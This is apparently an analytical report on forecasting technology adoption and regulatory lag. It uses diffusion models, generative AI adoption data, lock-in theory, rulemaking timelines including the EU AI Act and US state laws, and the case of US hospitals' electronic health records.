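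Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997) studied this kind of instability in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* by repeatedly fitting the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, a 10 percent increase in the observed share of adopters raised the estimated saturation level by about 5 percent and p by about 15 percent, and lowered q by about 10 percent. This pattern suggests that the early estimates were biased, because estimates that were merely imprecise should have moved up about as often as down.

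Real innovations might not follow the Bass model, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data that did, with some random noise. The estimates drifted in the same way. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted saturation level could be 20 percent too low and q, the imitation coefficient, 30 percent too high. A use that will eventually reach everyone might look as if it will stop at 80 percent. The estimates drift because the early part of the curve contains too little information to separate the model's three unknowns, and many combinations of saturation level and q produce almost the same early growth.

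Growth-curve estimates generally become stable only after new adoption has peaked, near the middle of the curve. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1990) concluded in *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* that by then the forecast comes too late to be much use. The delay may be worse for a regulator, because about half of the eventual users already have the product.

Getting past the midpoint doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed; Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 20 percent of Americans used the internet two years after its commercial launch in 1995, and 60 percent did after seven. A logistic curve that passes through those two points and levels off at 100 percent reaches 80 percent before the end of the tenth year. The actual share was 75 percent after twenty years, so the forecast would have been more than a decade too early.

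The same exercise works much better for the personal computer. Use was 20 percent three years after launch and about 40 percent after twelve. The curve through these points gives 61 percent after twenty years, and the actual figure was 66. The exercise seems to work less well for the internet because internet use rose very steeply and then took a long time to reach the last third of the population. Generative AI use has also risen steeply at the start, so the dates of August 2028 and January 2029 for 80 percent use are more likely to be too early than too late.

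It is also becoming possible to check forecasts about businesses. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted an S-curve to the share of American businesses paying for AI, using data from Ramp, a corporate card company. The share was then approaching 40 percent, and the curve reached about 80 percent by 2028. If the curve levels off at 100 percent, it implies a share of 55 to 61 percent in September 2026, depending on when in 2028 it reaches 80 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI that month, so the forecast may be on track or slightly behind. Epoch AI reweighted Ramp's customers to resemble American businesses in general, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

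### Whether technologies spread faster than they used to

A forecaster with little data on a new use can borrow a curve from older technologies, but may want to allow for a general speeding-up. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to arrive in 166 countries over the past two centuries. The average lag between invention and arrival was 45 years, and it was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

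This lag ends when a country first uses a technology, so it doesn't measure how fast the technology then spreads within the country. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Part of the shrinkage in the lag may also be an artefact, because a technology invented in 1980 cannot show a 45-year lag in data that end soon after 2000. The data include only the countries it reached quickly.

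Epoch AI studied spread within the United States, using a chart of the share of households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods. The fitted time to reach 70 percent of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives 12 years to reach half of households, whereas generative AI passed half of working-age adults in under three years. Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70 percent, and acknowledges the selection bias. This excluded the internet, because the chart's data ended before household internet adoption reached 70 percent.

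Straight-line trends like these can't continue for long. The time to reach 10 percent of households has hardly changed, while the time to reach 70 percent has been falling by almost three months every year. If both trends continued, technologies introduced in the mid-2040s would reach 70 percent as soon as they reached 10 percent. The historical trend is decent evidence that a new consumer technology will spread faster than the telephone did, but it isn't precise enough to predict dates.

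### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues compared the spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet, counting years from each one's first mass-market product. They counted from August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its model; from April 1995 for the internet, when the US National Science Foundation let it carry commercial traffic; and from November 2022 for generative AI. Counted this way, generative AI reached about 40 percent of adults in two years, while the internet took about five years and the PC about twelve.

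The choice of start dates is debatable, and Bick and colleagues say they based it partly on ChatGPT's answers. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale, would make the PC look even slower. Epoch AI discusses starting generative AI in 2020 with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. By that count, generative AI took about four years to reach 40 percent, close to the internet's five. Overall adoption of generative AI was faster than that of the PC under any reasonable choice of dates, but most of its lead over the internet depends on counting from ChatGPT's release.

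Measuring the time between two levels of adoption avoids the problem because it needs no launch date. Internet use rose from about 40 to 60 percent of Americans in roughly two years, and generative AI use rose from 45 to 61 percent in two years. Since the survey began, then, generative AI has spread at about the internet's pace or slightly slower, and its reputation for record speed comes from its first 21 months.

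Generative AI's lead over the PC also came mostly from use outside work. After two years, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 5 percent for PCs after three years. At work, the figures were 27 and 25 percent. Bick and colleagues point to cost as a likely reason, since PCs were expensive and many chatbots are free. Early versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described adoption at work as equally fast for both technologies, but the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 describes it as faster for generative AI.

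None of these curves measures depth of use. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. The share using generative AI at all rose by only about three percentage points between the first quarter and August. A forecaster tracking near-daily use would have seen rapid growth in the same months that the overall curve was flattening.

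### Booms and busts

Logistic and Bass curves can level off but never fall, because both models treat adoption as permanent. The share of American workers using generative AI at work seems to have fallen in 2026. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* gives 45 percent for May, and the Harvard University tracker gives 40.5 percent for August. With around 3,000 employed respondents in each survey, chance would seldom produce a drop of that size. One survey is not enough to establish a decline, but a forecaster using either model would have to treat the drop as an error in the data.

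Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which technologies can boom and crash. It has two parts. In one, each technology grows along a logistic curve whose ceiling can rise:

- growth of y = r × y × (1 − y / u)
- growth of u = σ × (how far related technologies are ahead of y, or zero if they are behind)

The level y is a technology's performance, production or demand, u is the ceiling on y, r is the growth rate, and σ sets how much related technologies raise the ceiling. Better chips, for example, could raise the ceiling for language models that had stopped improving. In this part of the model, growth may pause at a plateau and restart, but no technology collapses.

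The busts come from the other part of the model, which tracks supply, demand and investment. Investment increases supply, supply uses up demand, and investment then dries up until demand recovers. If investment is too high, the three start to oscillate. When Roman and Bertolotti joined the two parts, high investment or strong links between technologies produced chaotic cycles, in which the timing of the next crash is very hard to predict. The combined model reproduced the general pattern in 6.1 million transactions of non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that went through several booms and crashes.

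The model shows that simple assumptions can generate crashes, but it doesn't show that AI adoption will crash. Token transactions measure trading, which stops when buyers expect prices to fall, but an office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot has no such reason to stop. The model also has no variable for the share of people who use a technology. Its most useful idea for adoption forecasts is probably the moving ceiling, because a fixed ceiling caused problems for both Griliches' southern states and the US series.

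A crash in AI investment might not reduce the number of AI users. The share of Americans using the internet rose from about 40 to 60 percent between 2000 and 2002, even as the dot-com crash bankrupted many internet companies. An AI crash could have a bigger effect on adoption if companies that now give chatbots away at a loss had to start charging for them.

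## Why some uses become hard to reverse, and how long rules take

A growth curve can give a rough date by which a use will be common. How much that date matters depends on how hard the use will be to change by then, and on how long it takes to make a rule.

### Increasing returns

Economists speak of lock-in when people stay with a technology because switching would cost too much, even if another one would have suited them better from the start. The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It considers technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. In one example, people choose one after another between technologies A and B, and each person's payoff depends on how many have already chosen the same one.

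| Previous adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who chooses it too. After 100 people have chosen A, the next one gets 20 from A and still 4 from B, because nobody has tried B. If the first 100 had chosen B, the next person would get 34 from B.

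Suppose a government knows all this and wants people to use B. If payoffs rise evenly between the rows of the table, it has to subsidise about 20 people at the start, for a total of about 63, before B can compete without help. If it waits until 100 people have chosen A, it has to subsidise 54 people, for a total of about 435. So even without the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma, when the government knows from the beginning which technology is better, waiting makes the subsidy about seven times as large.

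Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes an earlier version of the model that includes chance. Half the adopters naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, its larger following outweighs the other group's preference, and everybody chooses it from then on. Until that happens, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings at coin tossing. Lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average if it requires a lead of 20 adopters, and 40,000 if it requires a lead of 200. Someone who knew every adopter's preferences still couldn't tell in advance which technology would win.

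Lock-in of this kind needs a fair number of users, and it ties them to one technology among several rivals. If every law firm in a city uses the same AI drafting program because every new recruit already knows it, the firms may be stuck with that program but still able to give up AI drafting. This matters much more to a regulator who wants the program redesigned than to one who wants lawyers to draft for themselves.

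### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to this layout by trial and error, while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. David estimated that Americans had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880, when rivals with other keyboards were coming onto the market. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers built it around QWERTY. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although newer mechanisms had removed the original reason for it.

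David pointed out that manufacturers could change their machines' keyboards more and more cheaply, while trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

David also thought that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. The evidence for this is thin. *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes a 1944 Navy study of fourteen typists, who needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis traced most of the claims for the layout to Dvorak, who seems to have run the Navy study. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse.

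In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also object more generally that costly lock-in should be rare. They accept that early choices persist, and that people sometimes regret a choice nobody could have known was wrong. But they doubt that markets often stay with a choice somebody knows is wrong, because that person could make money by correcting it. In Arthur's example, the owner of B could give it away to the first users and charge later ones.

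Video recorders are a test of whether an early lead locks in a market. Owners of compatible machines could swap tapes, so an early lead should have been decisive, and Sony's Betamax was about two years ahead in the United States. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

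Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that QWERTY is poor evidence of an expensive mistake, but their argument is less reassuring when a technology harms third parties. The owner of a rival technology has a reason to subsidise a switch if the rival is better for paying customers, but nobody makes money by protecting bystanders from the existing one.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that scholars have come to apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process with increasing returns. A use can also become hard to reverse without them.

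### Costs that a single user faces

A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to change from one technology to another. Suppose a contract-review program costs a firm $8 per contract to run, and a better program would cost $5 to run and $4 to buy and install. The firm will keep the old program, which it has already paid for, because $8 is less than $9. A new firm that had to pay $4 for either program would choose the better one. The old firm's decision is sensible, and it would be the same even if no other firm used the program.

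A firm can also lose customers when it switches technologies. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, modelled a firm that is at a disadvantage while it learns a new technology and that needs buyers to learn. If a rival takes those buyers, the disadvantage may last, so the firm may turn down a technology that would have left everyone better off. If the same is true of giving up a technology, a rule that binds all competitors on the same day would harm each of them less than a rule or lawsuit that affects only one firm.

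Skills can also lock a single organisation into a system. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still depended on it. An office that uses AI could have the opposite problem if it no longer employs anyone who can do the work without the software.

Such changes to how people work are hard to see from outside. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over carrying while people still pick and pack. Employment statistics record that the workers still have jobs, but not that their tasks have changed. The warehouse could redesign its floor around the robots before any official figure changed.

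Stored data mostly make it hard for a user to change suppliers. After two years with one AI assistant, a sales team may have its customer notes, meeting transcripts and saved instructions in the supplier's system. The team may be able to export the files but still lose the links between them. Telephone regulators dealt with a similar problem by requiring companies to let departing customers keep their numbers. A regulator could set a comparable rule for AI assistants, however widely they are used.

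Since these costs can all arise with the first user, the share of people who have adopted a use is a poor measure of how entrenched it is. The share who use it nearly every day is probably a better guide. Asking users what they would have to rebuild if they stopped would be better still.

### People who defend a use

In 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a feature to its app showing the long waits it said customers would face under the limit. Many customers complained to the city, and the mayor shelved the plan. The campaign delayed a cap by three years, during which Uber grew quickly. When the city council imposed one in 2018, far more cars were on the road.

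A campaign like this needs many customers. Firms can also lobby without them, and a few companies whose business depends on a use may fight hard against a rule even when few people have adopted the use.

### How long American agencies take

A US federal agency normally makes a regulation by drafting it, publishing the draft for comment and then publishing a final version. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules took just over four years on average. The four from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over one year, and the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies. The agencies also had to estimate when they had started, since staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking officially begins.

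GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to issue each one, with an average of 93 months. The nine that had a timetable from Congress or a court averaged 55 months, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49.

Even these averages are too low in one respect, because GAO could count only standards that OSHA had finished. OSHA was working on a silica dust standard by 1997 and issued it in 2016.

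Other counts are lower. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules take about two and a half years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the time at 4.4 years when the agency first asks the public whether and how it should regulate. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies.

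Cato's figure is lower partly because it is a median, which doesn't change whether the slowest rules take three years or thirty, and partly because it includes many rules from the agency that runs Medicare, which typically finishes one in just over a year. The higher figures are probably more relevant to AI, because officials told GAO that rules on new or complex issues usually take longer than routine ones.

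The Bass model gives a rough estimate of how widely a product spreads over these periods. If an agency began a rule on the day a product launched and finished it in four years, the average coefficients imply that 19 percent of eventual users would have adopted the product by the time the rule took effect. With OSHA's 93 months, the share would be about 56 percent. Generative AI spread much faster than these coefficients imply, and agencies seldom start on launch day.

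Agencies do have faster ways to make rules. They can issue a rule without first publishing a draft if they find "good cause", an exception that GAO examined in a 2026 report. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but GAO reported in 2012 that it had not done so since 1983 because it found the evidence the statute requires so hard to assemble. During the Covid pandemic, OSHA issued an emergency rule on vaccination and testing in large workplaces, but the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

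### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into being as a statute, but most of its obligations start long after its adoption.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties start for providers of general-purpose AI models |
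| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties start to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

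The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act hardly dealt with general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. The slowness helped in this case, since a faster process would have produced an Act without that chapter.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the postponement. A text of the amendment from the Council of the European Union gives as one reason the delay in preparing technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The regulation entered into force six days before the original deadline for hiring, education and credit. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU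 AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, stresses that the regulation did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

The EU's rules for AI in hiring will apply six years and seven months after they were proposed, if the current date holds. A forecaster in 2024 who used the date in the Official Journal would have been sixteen months too early. The amendment that postponed the rules took only eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close and large majorities agree.

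### American AI law

American AI law consists of state statutes, a few narrow federal ones, and older general laws that also apply to AI. Congress passed no general AI statute while the EU was negotiating and phasing in its own. The main federal law aimed at a particular AI use is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

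State legislatures have done more. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither would count as a specific rule for any one use, because both concern models. An Illinois law would count, because it requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. It took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's hiring duties are due to start.

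As in Europe, Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, in May 2024, and then postponed its start in August 2025. The law had been due to apply from February 2026.

State AI laws also face opposition from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a moratorium on such laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so each law binds companies until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Anyone forecasting an American rule therefore has to estimate the chances that it will pass and that it will survive.

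### What prompts a rule

Scandals can speed up rulemaking considerably. One of the EU's two new bans covers AI tools that make nude images of people without their consent, and Agence Europe links it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had produced such images on a large scale around New Year 2026, and the ban applied by December. Legislators were helped by being able to add the ban to the amendment postponing the high-risk duties, which was already under negotiation.

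Disasters don't always have this effect. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, an explosion at a sugar refinery killed 14 workers two years later, and iron dust killed five more at another plant three years after that. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

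Litigation can speed up rulemaking or delay it. OSHA issued standards much faster when it was under a court order or a deadline from Congress, but adverse court decisions delayed its benzene standard. Agencies can also miss deadlines. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began most of its rulemakings within two years of a mandate or safety recommendation, but met the legislative requirements in half of the cases or fewer.

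An agency that already has a broad mandate can act without a new rule. The Federal Trade Commission has long had the power to stop deceptive business practices. In 2024 it used this power against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000. OSHA can enforce employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Although it had no standard on crowds, it cited a retailer under that duty in 2009 after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death.

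### Whether law lags behind technology

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that "law lags technology" is a misleading description of most cases. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she points out that most new technologies fit under existing law without difficulty, so the law has no need to change every time technology does. Where difficulties do arise, she sorts them into four kinds:

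- People may want a new rule to ban, restrict or encourage a new activity.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies.
- An existing rule may cover things it shouldn't, or miss things it should cover.
- An existing rule may have lost its purpose.

A missing rule is only one of these, and a forecaster who looks for nothing else will misread some cases badly.

The FAA had maintained since 2007 that commercial drone operators in the United States needed its permission, and from 2014 it gave thousands of them individual exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board. A specific rule for small commercial drones did not take effect until August 2016, eleven months after Congress's deadline for the FAA to bring civil drones safely into American airspace. The rule looks late by the definition of oversight lag, but it mostly made legal what the FAA had treated as illegal.

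For years it was unclear whether the FAA was right about the earlier law. It fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for filming the University of Virginia from a drone in 2011. An administrative judge threw the fine out in March 2014, and an appeal board reversed that decision in November. Rules already existed, but they covered too much and were unclear at the edges, two of the difficulties Bennett Moses identifies.

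Lawmakers acted on human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a human. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. The British government thought its law on embryos already covered cloning until the High Court ruled in November 2001 that it didn't, and Parliament passed a ban nineteen days later.

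This speed would be hard to repeat for most AI uses. Cloning had no customers or industry to oppose a ban, and hardly anyone wanted to defend it. Even so, the US Congress never passed a ban, because its members could not agree on whether to also prohibit cloning embryos for research. The bans that did pass may also have achieved little. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and odds that low would have deterred most prospective parents even without a ban.

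Italy's action against ChatGPT shows how quickly a regulator can act under existing law. On 30 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Among its reasons were that ChatGPT had no age check and that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

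The authority applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had been in force since 2018. Because this was not a specific rule, the oversight lag continued. The authority could also demand only what data protection law covers, so it had no power to decide, for instance, whether students should write essays with a chatbot.

The episode was also a small natural experiment in reversing a use. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of Italian programmers on GitHub with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools to bypass internet restrictions. Four months after launch, a national block already disrupted some users and was easy to evade.

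Bennett Moses's argument fits the drone and Italian cases well, since a forecaster who asked only about specific rules would have missed the law that mattered. But the rulemaking process can cause long delays even when no new technology is involved. OSHA took 19 years to finish its standard for silica dust, an ancient hazard. When a use does need a new rule, that rule has to go through the same process.

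AI in hiring is probably such a case. Discrimination law has always applied to it, so a rejected applicant can sue over biased software. But the applicant first has to find out that the employer used the software and that it was biased. Requiring companies to test the system and keep records of how it works would help most with this, but the EU has postponed these requirements, among others, until December 2027.

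## Electronic health records

American hospitals' switch to electronic health records is a test case for both parts of a forecast: how fast a technology spreads and when the rules for it arrive. A records system stores patients' notes, test results and prescriptions, and doctors use it to order drugs and tests. Unlike a chatbot, it is bought by an institution. There is also decent evidence of what hospitals thought of these systems before they spread.

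### How the systems looked in 2008

Nobody seems to have asked hospitals in 2008 to rate electronic health records on Rogers' five attributes, but writing from before the surge in adoption covers most of the attributes.

The relative advantage of electronic health records was doubtful for the hospitals that had to pay for them. Harvard School of Public Health's *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records* (2009) describes a survey of 2,952 hospitals and gives the price of a system as $20 million to $200 million. Among hospitals without one, 73 percent said they lacked the capital, 44 percent worried about maintenance costs and 32 percent were unsure of the return.

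*Predicting computerized physician order entry system adoption in US hospitals* (Ford, McAlearney and colleagues, 2008) reports that doctors resisted electronic ordering because it changed how they worked, and that hospitals had trouble connecting it to their older software. Resistance was not obviously lower at hospitals that already had a system. *Only 1.5% of nonfederal hospitals report having full EHRs* (Silva, 2009) reports that 40 percent of those hospitals named physicians' resistance as a barrier, compared with 35 percent of hospitals without a system.

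The systems were also complex. Ford and colleagues describe them as hard to use and prone to failed installations, and 30 percent of the hospitals without such a system lacked the IT staff for one. Trialability was also low, because a hospital could start with a single ward but still had to commit to a very expensive purchase.

Observability is harder to score. PBS News Hour's *U.S. Hospitals Lag in Electronic Health Records Switch* (2009) notes that the federal hospitals for veterans had used electronic records for more than a decade. Other hospitals could therefore see the records in use, but they could also read about the failures elsewhere. Visible results presumably speed up adoption only if they are good.

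These ratings imply slow adoption, which Ford and colleagues predicted. They fitted the Bass model to three years of data on electronic ordering in urban hospitals, counting a hospital as an adopter only if it sent at least 75 percent of its medication orders electronically. Their best estimate was that adoption would not reach 80 percent until 2029. In their most pessimistic scenario, it would be only 20 percent in 2038. They considered subsidies but expected these to add adopters only "at the margin" because money would not fix the products.

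The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was slightly more optimistic. It expected about 45 percent of hospitals to have adopted electronic health records by 2019 under existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. CBO thought near-universal adoption would take about 25 years without any legislation.

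### Payments, penalties and the surge

Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus. From 2011, hospitals could collect incentive payments through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. To qualify, they had to own a certified records system and show "meaningful use" of it, for example by ordering drugs electronically for more than 30 percent of the patients who took any.

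Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, set out the payment formula. For a mid-sized hospital, the first year's Medicare payment was:

($1,770,000 + $200 × yearly discharges) × Medicare's share of patient days

A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of one half would receive about $1.9 million in the first year, then 75, 50 and 25 percent of that amount in the next three, for a total of $4.7 million. Medicaid could add more. Hospitals that started in 2014 or later got less. From October 2014, Medicare also reduced the annual increase in its rates for hospitals that were not meaningful users.

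The federal health IT office (ASTP) tracked adoption with a yearly survey. The figures below are from its *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). A "basic" system has ten functions, each working in at least one unit of the hospital. The certified column counts hospitals that possessed a certified system, whether or not they used all of it.

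| Year | Basic system | Certified system |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% | – |
| 2009 | 12.2% | – |
| 2010 | 15.6% | – |
| 2011 | 27.6% | 71.9% |
| 2012 | 44.4% | 85.2% |
| 2013 | 59.4% | 94.0% |
| 2014 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| 2015 | 83.8% | 96.0% |

The first three figures for basic systems lie almost exactly on a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.29 a year and a ceiling of 100 percent. Extended forwards, this curve gives 44 percent in 2015 and reaches 80 percent in 2020 or 2021, but hospitals had reached 80 percent by 2015.

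The forecast by Ford and colleagues was also much too slow, although they used a stricter measure. They expected electronic ordering to take at least 20 years to reach half of hospitals. The closest match in the ASTP data is the "comprehensive" system, which needs many more functions in every unit. The share of hospitals with one rose from 1.6 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2015.

The low starting figure makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because many hospitals had already begun the switch by 2008. That year, another 69 percent of hospitals kept their records partly on computers and partly on paper, according to *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026).

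### Hospitals that were not eligible

A sharp bend in a trend line doesn't prove that the payments caused it. The software might have improved around 2011, or hospitals might have started spending again after the recession.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha addressed this in 2017 by comparing eligible hospitals with those the HITECH Act had left out. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, which excluded psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. Their study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The table shows the average yearly rise in adoption, in percentage points.

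| Hospitals | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up by 11 points a year at eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points at hospitals that could not receive any money. Adler-Milstein and Jha subtracted the second figure from the first and credited the law with about 8 points a year. Better software or an economic recovery should have helped both groups, and the subtraction removes whatever affected them equally. Someone using only the trend line for eligible hospitals would have credited the law with all 11 points.

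The comparison still assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the law. This is questionable, because a psychiatric hospital has less use for X-ray results and drug orders than a general one. The eligible hospitals had also reached the point where S-curves steepen, while hardly any of the ineligible ones had adopted. However, the logistic curve through the 2008–2010 figures allows for this steepening, and it gives 44 percent for 2015. Subtracting eight points a year for five years from the actual 84 percent gives the same figure. Both methods are too rough for the exact match to mean much, but their agreement makes it harder to argue that the surge would have happened anyway.

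Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect. They compared independent hospitals that could expect large payments relative to their operating costs with those that could expect small ones. Adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimated that without the payments it would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent by 2013, which would mean the law brought adoption forward by two years. Because hospitals that would have bought a system anyway also collected the money, the payments came to $48 million for each additional adopter.

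The two estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital once it had signed a contract for either electronic ordering or electronic doctors' notes, which is much easier than having ten functions at work. Their data also end in 2011, before most of the surge in the ASTP figures, and their method misses any effect that was the same for all hospitals, such as a general belief that paper records had no future. The larger estimate is probably the better guide to working systems, but the smaller one suggests that a subsidy can pay for a lot of adoption that would have happened anyway.

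Rogers' theory predicted adoption well where there were no payments. Adoption was slow before the payments began, and it stayed slow in psychiatric hospitals, where use of basic systems rose from 7 percent in 2008 to only 15 percent in 2015. One can also defend the theory by counting a subsidy as part of relative advantage, as Rogers did. This is easier to justify than rescoring New Coke after it failed, because a forecaster could have raised the score for electronic records in February 2009, before adoption surged. But the forecaster could not have worked out from the ratings how much to raise it. The average hospital without a system could expect $5.3 million in total payments, about half the cost of even a cheap system on Dranove and colleagues' figures, yet nearly every hospital bought one.

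Adoption was probably easier because the people who disliked the systems most did not decide whether to adopt them. Hospital managers could accept the money and require doctors to change how they worked. The same would apply to an AI tool that staff find awkward but an insurer pays their employer to use.

### Certification, devices and information blocking

The government started certifying systems before it paid for them. Under rules issued in 2010, testing bodies checked whether each product had the required functions and security features. Certification spread quickly because hospitals needed certified systems to receive the government's payments.

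The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered electronic health record software a medical device but had largely refrained from enforcing its device rules. In February 2010 an FDA official testified that the agency had received 260 reports of malfunctions in health software over two years, including reports of 44 injuries and six deaths.

By November 2011, 72 percent of hospitals had a certified electronic records system. That month the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, published a report on the safety of health software. The institute found that electronic records had not yet improved medication safety as much as expected, and recommended that hospitals keep testing their systems in actual use. It also asked for a federal body to investigate deaths and injuries linked to the software, and for the FDA to step in if the industry made too little progress.

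In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded most patient-record software from the legal definition of a medical device. It also excluded programs that advise doctors on treatment, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. This requirement is a reasonable safeguard against bad advice, but it doesn't help when the system fails to warn about a dangerous prescription, because the doctor then has nothing to review.

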